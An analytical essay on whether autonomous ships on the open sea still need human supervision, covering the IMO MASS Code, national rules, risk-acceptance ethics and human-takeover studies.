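IMO's main concession is that remote operators may keep a safe watch from a control centre instead of on board. They may also share the watch with the crew if it is clear who is responsible for what. They should be at least as qualified as the STCW convention requires for the same work on board, and their tasks should keep them attentive. The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. If it is approved for one ship and its owner wants to add a second, the authority may have to review whether the assumptions behind the first approval still hold. IMO does not cap the number of ships per operator.

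Keeping watch from shore depends on a communications link, which should keep working after any single failure. If the link still drops or degrades, the ship should take the necessary measures, which may include entering a fallback state. A ship without a crew might have to slow down if it loses contact with shore, even with no one nearby.

The override should be simple to operate, be independent of the system it controls, and let a person take control immediately. Even if the switch meets these requirements, the person's response time still matters.

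### How far an empty bridge fits

An empty bridge is easiest to reconcile with the Code when somebody else is keeping the watch.

| Arrangement on the open sea | Is anyone keeping a watch? | Is anyone ready to take over? | Where is the master? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crew on board, remote operators on watch | Yes, from shore | Yes, while the link works | On board |
| Crew on board, officer awake and on call | Only if the authority counts being on call as a watch | Perhaps, if the alarm comes early enough | On board |
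| Crew on board, everyone asleep until an alarm | No, unless the authority accepts the software as the watch | Doubtful | On board, asleep |
| No crew, remote operators on watch | Yes, from shore | Yes, while the link works | Ashore |
| No crew, nobody on watch | No | No | Ashore, unable to intervene in time |

The Polaris and B ZERO schemes belong in the second row. The Finnish project ECAMARIS, which would also let the crew sleep, extends into the third. The simple rule would allow the last row on an empty sea, but that conflicts with the IMO's requirements for a watch, for people ready to take over and for a master able to intervene.

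The authority may still authorise the schemes in the second and third rows if the owner lists every point at which the ship deviates from existing rules and justifies the alternative. It could accept that sensors, software and an officer on call are together as safe as an ordinary watch. SOLAS already allows something similar for engine rooms, which may be left unattended for periods if alarms reach an engineer on call.

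The rule on night watches makes the authority's decision harder. From 1991 to 1998, IMO considered whether one person could keep the night watch alone, and it kept the requirement for two. A ship with an empty bridge has nobody looking out, however good its equipment. Accepting such a ship would be a much larger step than allowing a one-person night watch, for which shipowners are still seeking new trials.

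### Rescue, and the people who come aboard

Because every autonomous ship has a master, the duty to help people in distress applies even if the ship has no crew. The IMO expects each ship and its control centre to have a plan that enables the master to give this help. The rescue equipment on board should be safe to use without a crew. Rescued people should have somewhere safe to stay until they can be put ashore, and a way to talk to the control centre.

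The plan works only if somebody receives the distress call, decides whether the ship is the right one to respond and sends it there. Most distress calls come by radio or satellite and concern people far beyond the range of the ship's own sensors. An owner who had dismissed the supervisors because nobody was near the ship would have nobody to handle these calls.

The Code also has a gap concerning rescue. If any crew or other person is on board, the master "should be physically present on board". Taken literally, this would put an uncrewed ship in breach as soon as it picked up a castaway, since its master is ashore. IMO presumably meant people on a planned voyage, because the Code's chapter on rescue assumes that the ship will carry survivors. But the two provisions do not refer to each other, and a master who had just taken people aboard would have to choose between them.

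Several provisions protect people who board a ship without a crew. Fire-extinguishing systems should warn anyone nearby before they discharge, and it should be possible to isolate them before anyone enters the compartment. Outside firefighters should receive information about the fire and the ship's condition. Machinery should not start by itself or on a remote command while authorised people are working on it. Locking the machinery this way during the tow might have prevented an inadvertent command from starting the engine of the craft that capsized a support boat in Channel Islands Harbor.

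### National rules: Britain and Norway

On the high seas, the state whose flag a ship flies has almost exclusive authority over it. If that state allowed it to sail with no one on the bridge, the ship could cross an ocean without any other state's permission, even though it would pass fishing crews from many states. Closer to shore, the coastal state also has some authority. Two of the more developed sets of national rules for uncrewed vessels differ considerably from each other.

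The third edition of Britain's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, covers vessels under 24 metres. Owners can look up what an unmanned boat needs in its annex on "remotely operated unmanned vessels", a term that implies an operator. Workboats in general must meet stricter standards to go further from a safe haven, with thresholds at 20, 60 and 150 nautical miles. Distance from land therefore adds to the requirements, because help is further away, whereas under the simple rule it would remove one.

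Norway judges each project separately. A 2020 circular from the Norwegian Maritime Authority covers ships that are to sail wholly or partly without a crew. The owner describes the intended operation, analyses the risks and shows that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one. The process builds on an IMO guideline for approving alternative designs, which IMO later also used as the basis for approvals under the MASS Code.

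The British approach gives the owner of a small survey boat more certainty but gives little guidance to the owner of an ore carrier. The Norwegian approach can cover almost any kind of ship but requires a new analysis each time. It also gives more weight to low traffic, because an owner can offer evidence of it for a particular route. In both countries, that evidence may help an owner move the watch ashore, but a watch is still required.

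### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO plans to make the Code binding through a new chapter of SOLAS.

| Date | Planned step |
| --- | --- |
| 14 to 18 December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee's 112th session re-establishes the working group on autonomous ships, which will plan a phase for gathering experience with the voluntary Code |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory Code, using the results of that phase, and on the amendments to SOLAS |
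| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption of the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

The December session had not begun as of 5 December 2026. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the treaty amendments up for adoption there, which concern other subjects. The amendments to the navigation chapter of SOLAS would let coastal states receive ships' position reports free of charge.

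Until 2032 at the earliest, each flag state decides how closely to follow the Code, within the binding rules on look-out and watchkeeping. The accident records of ships that follow the Code will omit collisions that a person prevented, as EMSA's statistics do. IMO could narrow this gap by asking owners to report how often a person had to step in.

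## Does the argument for dropping supervision hold?

An owner can reply that the rules for ships are out of date and that the argument for the simple rule is sound. That argument rests on the premises that people supervise a vehicle only to stop it hurting someone, and that in a certain area it can hurt nobody. Even if both are true, they show only that supervision is unnecessary there. Owners who want to remove supervision usually rely on a further premise, that its burdens outweigh its benefits.

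### Is protecting people the only reason to supervise?

An uncrewed tanker that breaks up in an empty ocean hurts no one, but its oil kills seabirds and can reach a coast weeks later. The plain rule would let that tanker sail unwatched. A defender of the rule can answer that constant watching adds little, because somebody on call usually has enough time to send a tug when a ship breaks down far from land. Constant watching does even less for whales, because an officer can rarely see one in time to turn a large ship. A slower speed or a different route, chosen before departure, probably protects them better.

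Owners may risk their own ships, and cargo if its owners and insurers agree, but not other people's seabed cables. This objection mainly concerns shallow water, because an anchor can't reach a cable thousands of metres down. In shallow water, a ship can drag an anchor for hours before anyone notices. Software could raise an alarm when the ship slows down for no apparent reason.

Hijacking is harder to answer, because an attacker who takes control of a vehicle can steer it out of the empty area and towards people. We can learn little about this danger from past accidents. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, reviewed official reports on 100 ship accidents and asked how each would have gone with nobody on board. They left out terrorism and piracy by computer, since no report described either, and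 warned that the consequences could be devastating. A person on call can respond to an intruder alarm by stopping the engine. Constant watching would add little against an attacker who controls the data link, because the attacker could make everything look normal to the watcher.

A ship may also be the only one close enough to rescue somebody. Wróbel and his co-authors found that in eight of 19 collisions, the damage was serious enough for a ship to need help from shore, or for its crew to abandon it and wait for another vessel to pick them up. An uncrewed ship would struggle to take survivors aboard. According to an abstract for a JAMS seminar, it could still be good at finding them, because it carries more sensors than an ordinary ship and has a live link to shore. Software can forward a distress call to someone on call, but a castaway without a radio has to be noticed, which requires sensors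 that watch continuously, though not necessarily a person who does.

Finally, if a ship sinks a fishing boat, the families and the courts need someone who can answer for it. A person with no information and no power to act could only be a scapegoat. The master of an ordinary ship answers for what happens while he is asleep because he set the orders for the watch and the officer can wake him. A master ashore could answer on the same terms if he had approved the conditions and stayed reachable.

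| Other reason for supervision | What a person has to do | Time available far from land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing a spill after a breakdown | Find the fault and send a tug | Usually days |
| Fire or flooding on board | Seal off, cool or pump out the space | Minutes |
| Intruders | Stop the engine and alert the authorities | Minutes to hours |
| People in distress | Decide whether the ship should go, and turn it | Minutes |
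| Answering for the vehicle | Approve the plan and explain the outcome | Before and after the voyage |

The premise is therefore false as stated, but the objections justify less supervision than they first seem to. They give the owner of a vehicle in an empty ocean reasons to keep somebody on call, but much weaker reasons to keep somebody watching.

### May a tiny risk count as none?

The claim that nobody is in danger is seldom literally true on the open sea. In an ocean with one small boat per 1,000 square miles, nearly one passage in five would include a collision course. The owner therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is too small to matter, or what risk analysts call *de minimis*.

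There is a good case for a cut-off of this kind. Everybody imposes tiny risks on others, for instance by driving to a shop, and if all such risks were wrong, nearly everything would be. Attention is also limited, and an operator who spends the night watching empty ocean is not helping a ship through a crowded strait. Estimates of very low risks also become guesswork, so arguing over whether a risk is one in 10 million or one in 100 million may settle nothing.

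The first objection is that small risks add up. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called it a mistake to ignore a very small chance when people will take it very many times. An owner can also make a risk look smaller by measuring it over a smaller unit. The ore carrier that misses one boat in 1,000 causes 0.0004 expected casualties per passage, but only one in ten million per mile. If the cut-off were one in a million per mile, every mile of the voyage would pass, even for a ship ten times as dangerous.

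An authority could avoid this by setting one limit for all ships together and dividing it among them. If it allowed one expected casualty a year from 50,000 passages, each passage's share would be 0.00002 expected casualties. Even the ship that misses only one boat in 10,000 would exceed its share by a factor of two.

A limit on total risk can still allow a high risk to a few people, because the total is the same however the risk is distributed. Suppose autonomous ships cause, on average, one death in 50 years among 100,000 people who work or sail on some ocean. The average risk is one in 5 million a year. If nearly all of the danger falls on 200 fishers who moor beside the main shipping route, each of them faces a risk of about one in 10,000 a year, 500 times the average. Only an individual limit, like the one the FAA sets for launches, would protect the fishers, and it would have to cover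 the combined risk from every ship that passes them.

A cut-off also leaves out the cost of removing the risk. Two ships may pose the same one-in-a-million risk to a fishing crew, but one owner could remove most of it with a cheap alarm and the other only by rebuilding the ship. It seems wrong to excuse both owners because the risk is small.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, proposes instead that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, although other considerations can override it. On his account, exposure is acceptable when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers are an easy case, since each endangers the others and all of them gain from the roads. A fishing crew and an ore carrier are in a different position, because the carrier can kill the crew but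 the crew can hardly harm the carrier.

Shipowners can reply that fishers also gain from cheap shipping, because they buy fuel, engines and food that ships brought. But the owner keeps most of the money saved by leaving the bridge unstaffed. On Hansson's principle, owners would have a better case if they gave something back to the people at risk, for instance by paying for radar reflectors and position transmitters on small boats. Critics of his criterion can object that "advantage" is vague, and that any one fisher who gained nothing could veto a useful technology. Hansson partly answers this by judging whole systems of risk-taking rather than each exposure separately, but he leaves open how much advantage is enough.

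In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), Hansson treated as a fallacy the argument that people who accept one risk must also accept every smaller one. A shipowner would commit this fallacy by arguing that a passing unattended ship adds almost nothing to the risk fishers already accept in one of the most dangerous jobs. Unlike storms, unattended ships are not a risk that fishers must accept in order to fish.

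Whether a tiny risk may be ignored depends on the total risk across the fleet, the risk to the most exposed person and how much it would cost the owner to reduce it. An operator cannot determine any of these just from knowing that tonight's stretch of ocean is quiet.

### What a watcher adds

People lose track of a situation when they have nothing to do, so an owner cannot simply keep someone at a screen to watch a machine. Rødseth and Wennersberg advise against having one operator continuously monitor one ship on which nothing happens most of the time, and prefer an operator on call.

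Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, tested how well people take over from an autonomous ship. They had 32 people, 16 licensed navigators and 16 regular players of video games, supervise simulated passenger ferries on a canal in Trondheim from a control room. A ferry could stop for one boat by itself, but stopping put it in the path of another, and the participants had to notice this and steer clear. Some watched one ferry in light traffic and others watched three in heavier traffic. The danger arose after 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring, and participants had 20 or 60 seconds to avoid the collision, with or without a warning from the system.

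| Ferries supervised | Warning | In control in time, given 20 seconds | In control in time, given 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three | No | 0% | 100% |

Operators who took over in time did not always do so safely. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as safe if the ferry was still more than about 15 metres from both boats when the operator took control. The chance of a timely and safe takeover was about 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and about 20 per cent with 20 seconds. The navigators did no better than the gamers. Boredom had no significant effect on how quickly people took over, but it did affect how well they did so.

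The groups behind these percentages were small, and the experiment left out one of the main ways supervision fails. The researchers made sure that participants saw and heard the warnings, and told them to keep monitoring the screens. A real operator on a long night shift may neither notice the warnings nor keep monitoring. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) reported on the same kind of sessions in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, and also found worse performance with three vessels, with less time and without decision support.

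The results are more encouraging than they look for a ship in mid-ocean. Everyone took control in time when they had 60 seconds, and on the open sea the warning can come many minutes ahead. The danger is a failure that triggers no warning. People watching one ferry usually caught such a failure, even with 20 seconds to act, but nobody watching three ferries did. A constant watch is therefore useful mainly for catching failures the system misses, and it loses much of that value when the operator has several ships to watch.

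A survey gives some idea of how quickly a crew can respond on board. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about times when an officer had called them to the bridge. They argue that, to the captain, a ship under a junior officer is much like an autonomous one, because it runs without the captain until something goes wrong. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

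The captains also described the most stressful call they could remember, in which they had 8.1 minutes on average before it was too late to act and used about three. That is a comfortable margin on average, but a captain who needs 10 minutes would arrive too late for the average such call. B ZERO's 12-minute alarm would be just long enough for the slowest emergency response in the survey.

These figures are volunteers' recollections, and they describe a handover between people, which could not happen on an empty bridge. In 37 of the most stressful cases, captains rated the officer's handover effective 27 times and ineffective once. They rated the bridge's own alarms and messages effective 18 times and ineffective 11 times. With no officer on the bridge, the captain would have to learn what is wrong from those alarms and messages alone, and they currently convey it poorly.

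The alarm also has to reach someone. Øie (2020), in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, used a two-day workshop of industry experts held for EMSA to list ways this could fail. The officer may have left the portable alarm in a cabin, its battery may be flat, or the engine room may be too noisy for the officer to hear it. The officer may be inside a tank, or may stay away because the last twenty alarms came to nothing. The experts also worried that officers would acknowledge minor alarms and forget them, such as one for a damaged hatch that becomes serious only when a storm arrives. Øie's remedies, which are cheap by shipbuilding standards, include passing an unanswered alarm to the off-duty officer and sounding it earlier when the officer is further from the bridge.

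### One operator and several ships

The saving from supervision ashore comes mostly from sharing each operator among several ships. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for one operator to look after up to six ships on quiet open sea, spending about 10 minutes on each every hour. Each ship would then go unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, covering 12.5 miles at 15 knots. For the ore carrier on the ocean with one boat per 1,000 square miles, a failure that went undetected for more than 40 minutes, slightly less than that gap, would no longer pass the lowest threshold in the FAA's rule on abort systems. The review adds that current displays make it hard to monitor even one ship properly.

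Companies are gradually testing remote supervision of several ships at once. In July 2025, the Norwegian operator Massterly received approval to run one ship from shore, and in October it received approval for two per operator. In early 2026 it began a trial with three, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The ships still carried bridge crews, and the operator said that talking to them made the arrangement work. NYK (2026), a Japanese shipping company, describes plans to demonstrate four autonomous vessels, including a passenger ferry, with simultaneous support from shore.

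There is less evidence from research. Murai (2026), in *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, had an experienced captain watch four ships at once in replayed voyages and measured his eye movements and heart activity. The captain's workload stayed stable, and where he looked depended on how crowded the water was. Murai did not report how many dangers the captain noticed, so the stable workload could mean that the task was manageable or that he was missing dangers. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, knew of no published demonstration in which one operator supervised several vessels acceptably under realistic conditions.

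Christensen and colleagues try to make an operator's slow response matter less. In their system, software that can interpret camera images picks a cautious manoeuvre, or holds position, until a person takes over. It is designed for dangers that radar can't interpret, such as a flag marking divers in the water or a vessel on fire. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes and in one run on the water. If it worked as well in mid-ocean, it would replace some of the judgement a remote operator contributes in the first minute, though it can react only to dangers it detects.

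Other researchers assume more people per ship. Kato (2026), in *Monitoring of One Vessel*, had 16 deck officers work in pairs on a single simulated ship, one keeping watch and the other deciding on manoeuvres. The system handed control to them when another vessel would pass too close in less than 12 minutes. In questionnaires, the officers stressed that remote operators need experience at sea. That seems at odds with the Trondheim result, where gamers matched the navigators, but steering a small ferry around two boats with a joystick is a much simpler task than judging an encounter between ships. Neither study shows who should be on call for an ore carrier.

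The premise that the burdens of supervision outweigh its benefits is therefore partly right. Paying someone to watch an empty sea brings little benefit, and even less as the number of ships grows. Keeping someone on call is very useful if the alarm comes early enough and makes clear what is wrong.

### What changes when the crew leaves

A shipowner may go beyond leaving the bridge unattended and remove the whole crew. De Vos and Hekkenberg (2020) point out that this lowers the risk even if accidents stay equally common, because the crew's lives are no longer at stake. The owner could count this as a benefit of dropping on-board supervision altogether.

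The review of 100 accidents only partly supports the idea. Wróbel and his co-authors used reports from 1999 to 2015 on accidents that killed 63 people, including rescuers. For each, they asked whether an unmanned ship would have been more or less likely to have the accident, and whether the damage would have been greater or smaller.

| Accident | Number | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
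| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In total, 47 accidents are less likely and 16 more likely. But the improvement in groundings and collisions depends on the assumption that the control system would handle most conditions and notice unexpected ones in ample time, with an operator ashore to call. An owner needs to show that a ship can do this. Wróbel and colleagues rated only about 30 per cent of their judgements as having low uncertainty, and they had no reports of accidents that crews had prevented.

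Once an accident has begun, a crew is harder to replace. In 16 of the 24 fires, an unmanned ship would have suffered more damage. In five others it might have done better, because crew members died or went missing, which delayed the release of gas to smother the fire. The container ship Charlotte Maersk caught fire in July 2010, three hours after leaving Malaysia. Crew members directed water at vital spots and opened containers to put out smaller fires inside them. With help from other ships and an aircraft, they needed more than 24 hours to bring the fire under control. The ship lost about 160 containers, and one crew member had breathing problems from the smoke.

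Fires matter more in this argument than their share of all accidents suggests. Of the 22 accidents in the sample that happened on ocean passages, 11 were fires or explosions and three were collisions. The researchers did not choose the reports to be representative, so these counts are not accident rates. But they suggest that on the open sea, where the simple rule would withdraw people first, people may be most useful in emergencies other than collisions. Similarly, none of the captains in the later survey listed fire among the usual reasons for a call to the bridge, but fire came up when they described the most stressful call.

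A ship with an empty bridge still has people on board to fight a fire, which is an advantage over an empty ship, but those people remain in danger. Owners may also use the empty bridge to sail with a smaller crew. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a drill on the new container ship Genbu with six people instead of the usual eight or nine. The starting assumption was that a smaller crew must be as safe in an emergency as the crew of a conventional ship.

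In *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021) sorted recorded deaths and ship losses by accident type, ship type and size, then estimated how much autonomy might reduce them under several scenarios. They expected the largest gain on cargo ships under 120 metres, which account for most of the ships and lives lost. Ships of that size often trade along coasts, where other vessels are close by and the simple rule would not apply. A 340-metre ore carrier in mid-ocean fits the rule far better, but there are fewer lives to save on ships of that size.

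### Three justifications and three vehicles

An owner who gives up the simple rule of zero exposure can still argue for less supervision on either of two grounds. Under proportionality, the duty to supervise grows with the risk. Under equivalence, the MASS Code's standard, the ship must be as safe as a conventional one. Either can lead to a very different result from the zero-exposure rule.

Three hypothetical vehicles are in mid-ocean, and it is certain that no other vessel is within a day's sailing. One is an underwater glider that has lost power and is drifting at the surface, one is an ore carrier with its crew on board but nobody on the bridge, and one is a loaded tanker with no crew.

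| | Zero exposure | Proportionality | Equivalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting glider | No supervision | An occasional check of its position, so that someone can collect it | Unclear, because no crewed ship does the same job |
| Ore carrier with crew | Supervision, because its own crew could die | An officer on call, with an alarm that comes early enough | Allowed if the software and the officer on call match an ordinary watch |
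| Laden tanker without crew | No supervision | Close monitoring from shore and a tug within reach | Allowed if it prevents and limits fires and spills as well as a crewed tanker does |

The zero-exposure rule gives the strangest results. It allows the tanker, which could do the most damage of the three, to run unsupervised, but not the ore carrier. If one fast motorboat enters the area, exposure is no longer zero and the glider needs a supervisor, though all a supervisor could do is warn the boat. The tanker would then need a supervisor too, but only because of the motorboat, even though the risk of an oil spill already mattered.

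Proportionality gives the most sensible results in all three cases, but it requires an estimate of the risk, and the failure rates needed for that estimate are mostly unmeasured. People can also disagree about how much supervision is enough. EASA's levels for drones show that a regulator can settle such disputes in advance with a table, though some of the boundaries are crude.

Equivalence avoids some of this, because an owner and a critic can compare the same ship with and without an officer. But it doesn't apply to a glider, and it can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. The figures below reuse the invented risks that the ore carrier poses to people in small boats and add an invented risk to its crew.

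| Expected casualties per passage | People in small boats | The ship's own crew | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional ship | 0.00008 | 0.0005 | 0.00058 |
| Ship without a crew | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The ship without a crew is safer in total, but it is five times as dangerous for the people in the boats, who never agreed to take over the crew's share of the risk. De Vos and Hekkenberg suggest that design rules for unmanned ships could be looser at an equivalent level of safety, because no crew is at risk. If designers used that margin to install cheaper steering or collision avoidance, people outside the ship would bear the added risk. An authority can prevent this by requiring equivalent safety separately for people outside the ship. This requirement works well as a minimum, with proportionality determining how much more safety a dangerous cargo requires.

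### Who has to prove it

The owner creates the risk, gains from leaving the bridge unmanned and holds the data on how the software performs. A fishing crew that never learns the ship's name cannot show that the ship's radar misses wooden boats. These are strong reasons to make the owner prove both that the area is empty and that the ship can manage alone. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, took this position in work on remotely operated vessels whose crews include certified boatmasters. It treats the total loss of the data link as a critical concern "unless proven otherwise". Until the vessel has a reliable fallback, a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse.

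The objection is that a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban. An owner would need about 15,000 passages to show by trial alone that the software misses no more than one boat in 1,000. Meanwhile, ships keep sailing with officers who may be tired, distracted or, like the master of the Solong, ineffective as a look-out. Autonomy might save the most lives on smaller ships, so delaying it there could lead to avoidable deaths.

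An owner has less to prove when making a narrower claim. Showing that an awake officer will reach the bridge within 12 minutes of an independent alarm is much easier than showing that no officer will ever be needed, and the owner can test the narrower claim on every voyage while a crew is still on board. Massterly's progress from one ship to two and then three followed this pattern. Øie concluded that the need for supervision is directly related to the system's reliability, so an owner who demonstrates more reliability can fairly ask for less supervision.

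If the authority refuses an application, it should say what evidence would change its mind, since otherwise no owner could meet the burden of proof. It can ask for much less evidence when the vehicle can do little harm. For a glider, a single study of what happens when a boat hits it and a limit on where it may surface might be enough. For a laden tanker, the owner would have to show how somebody will put out a fire.
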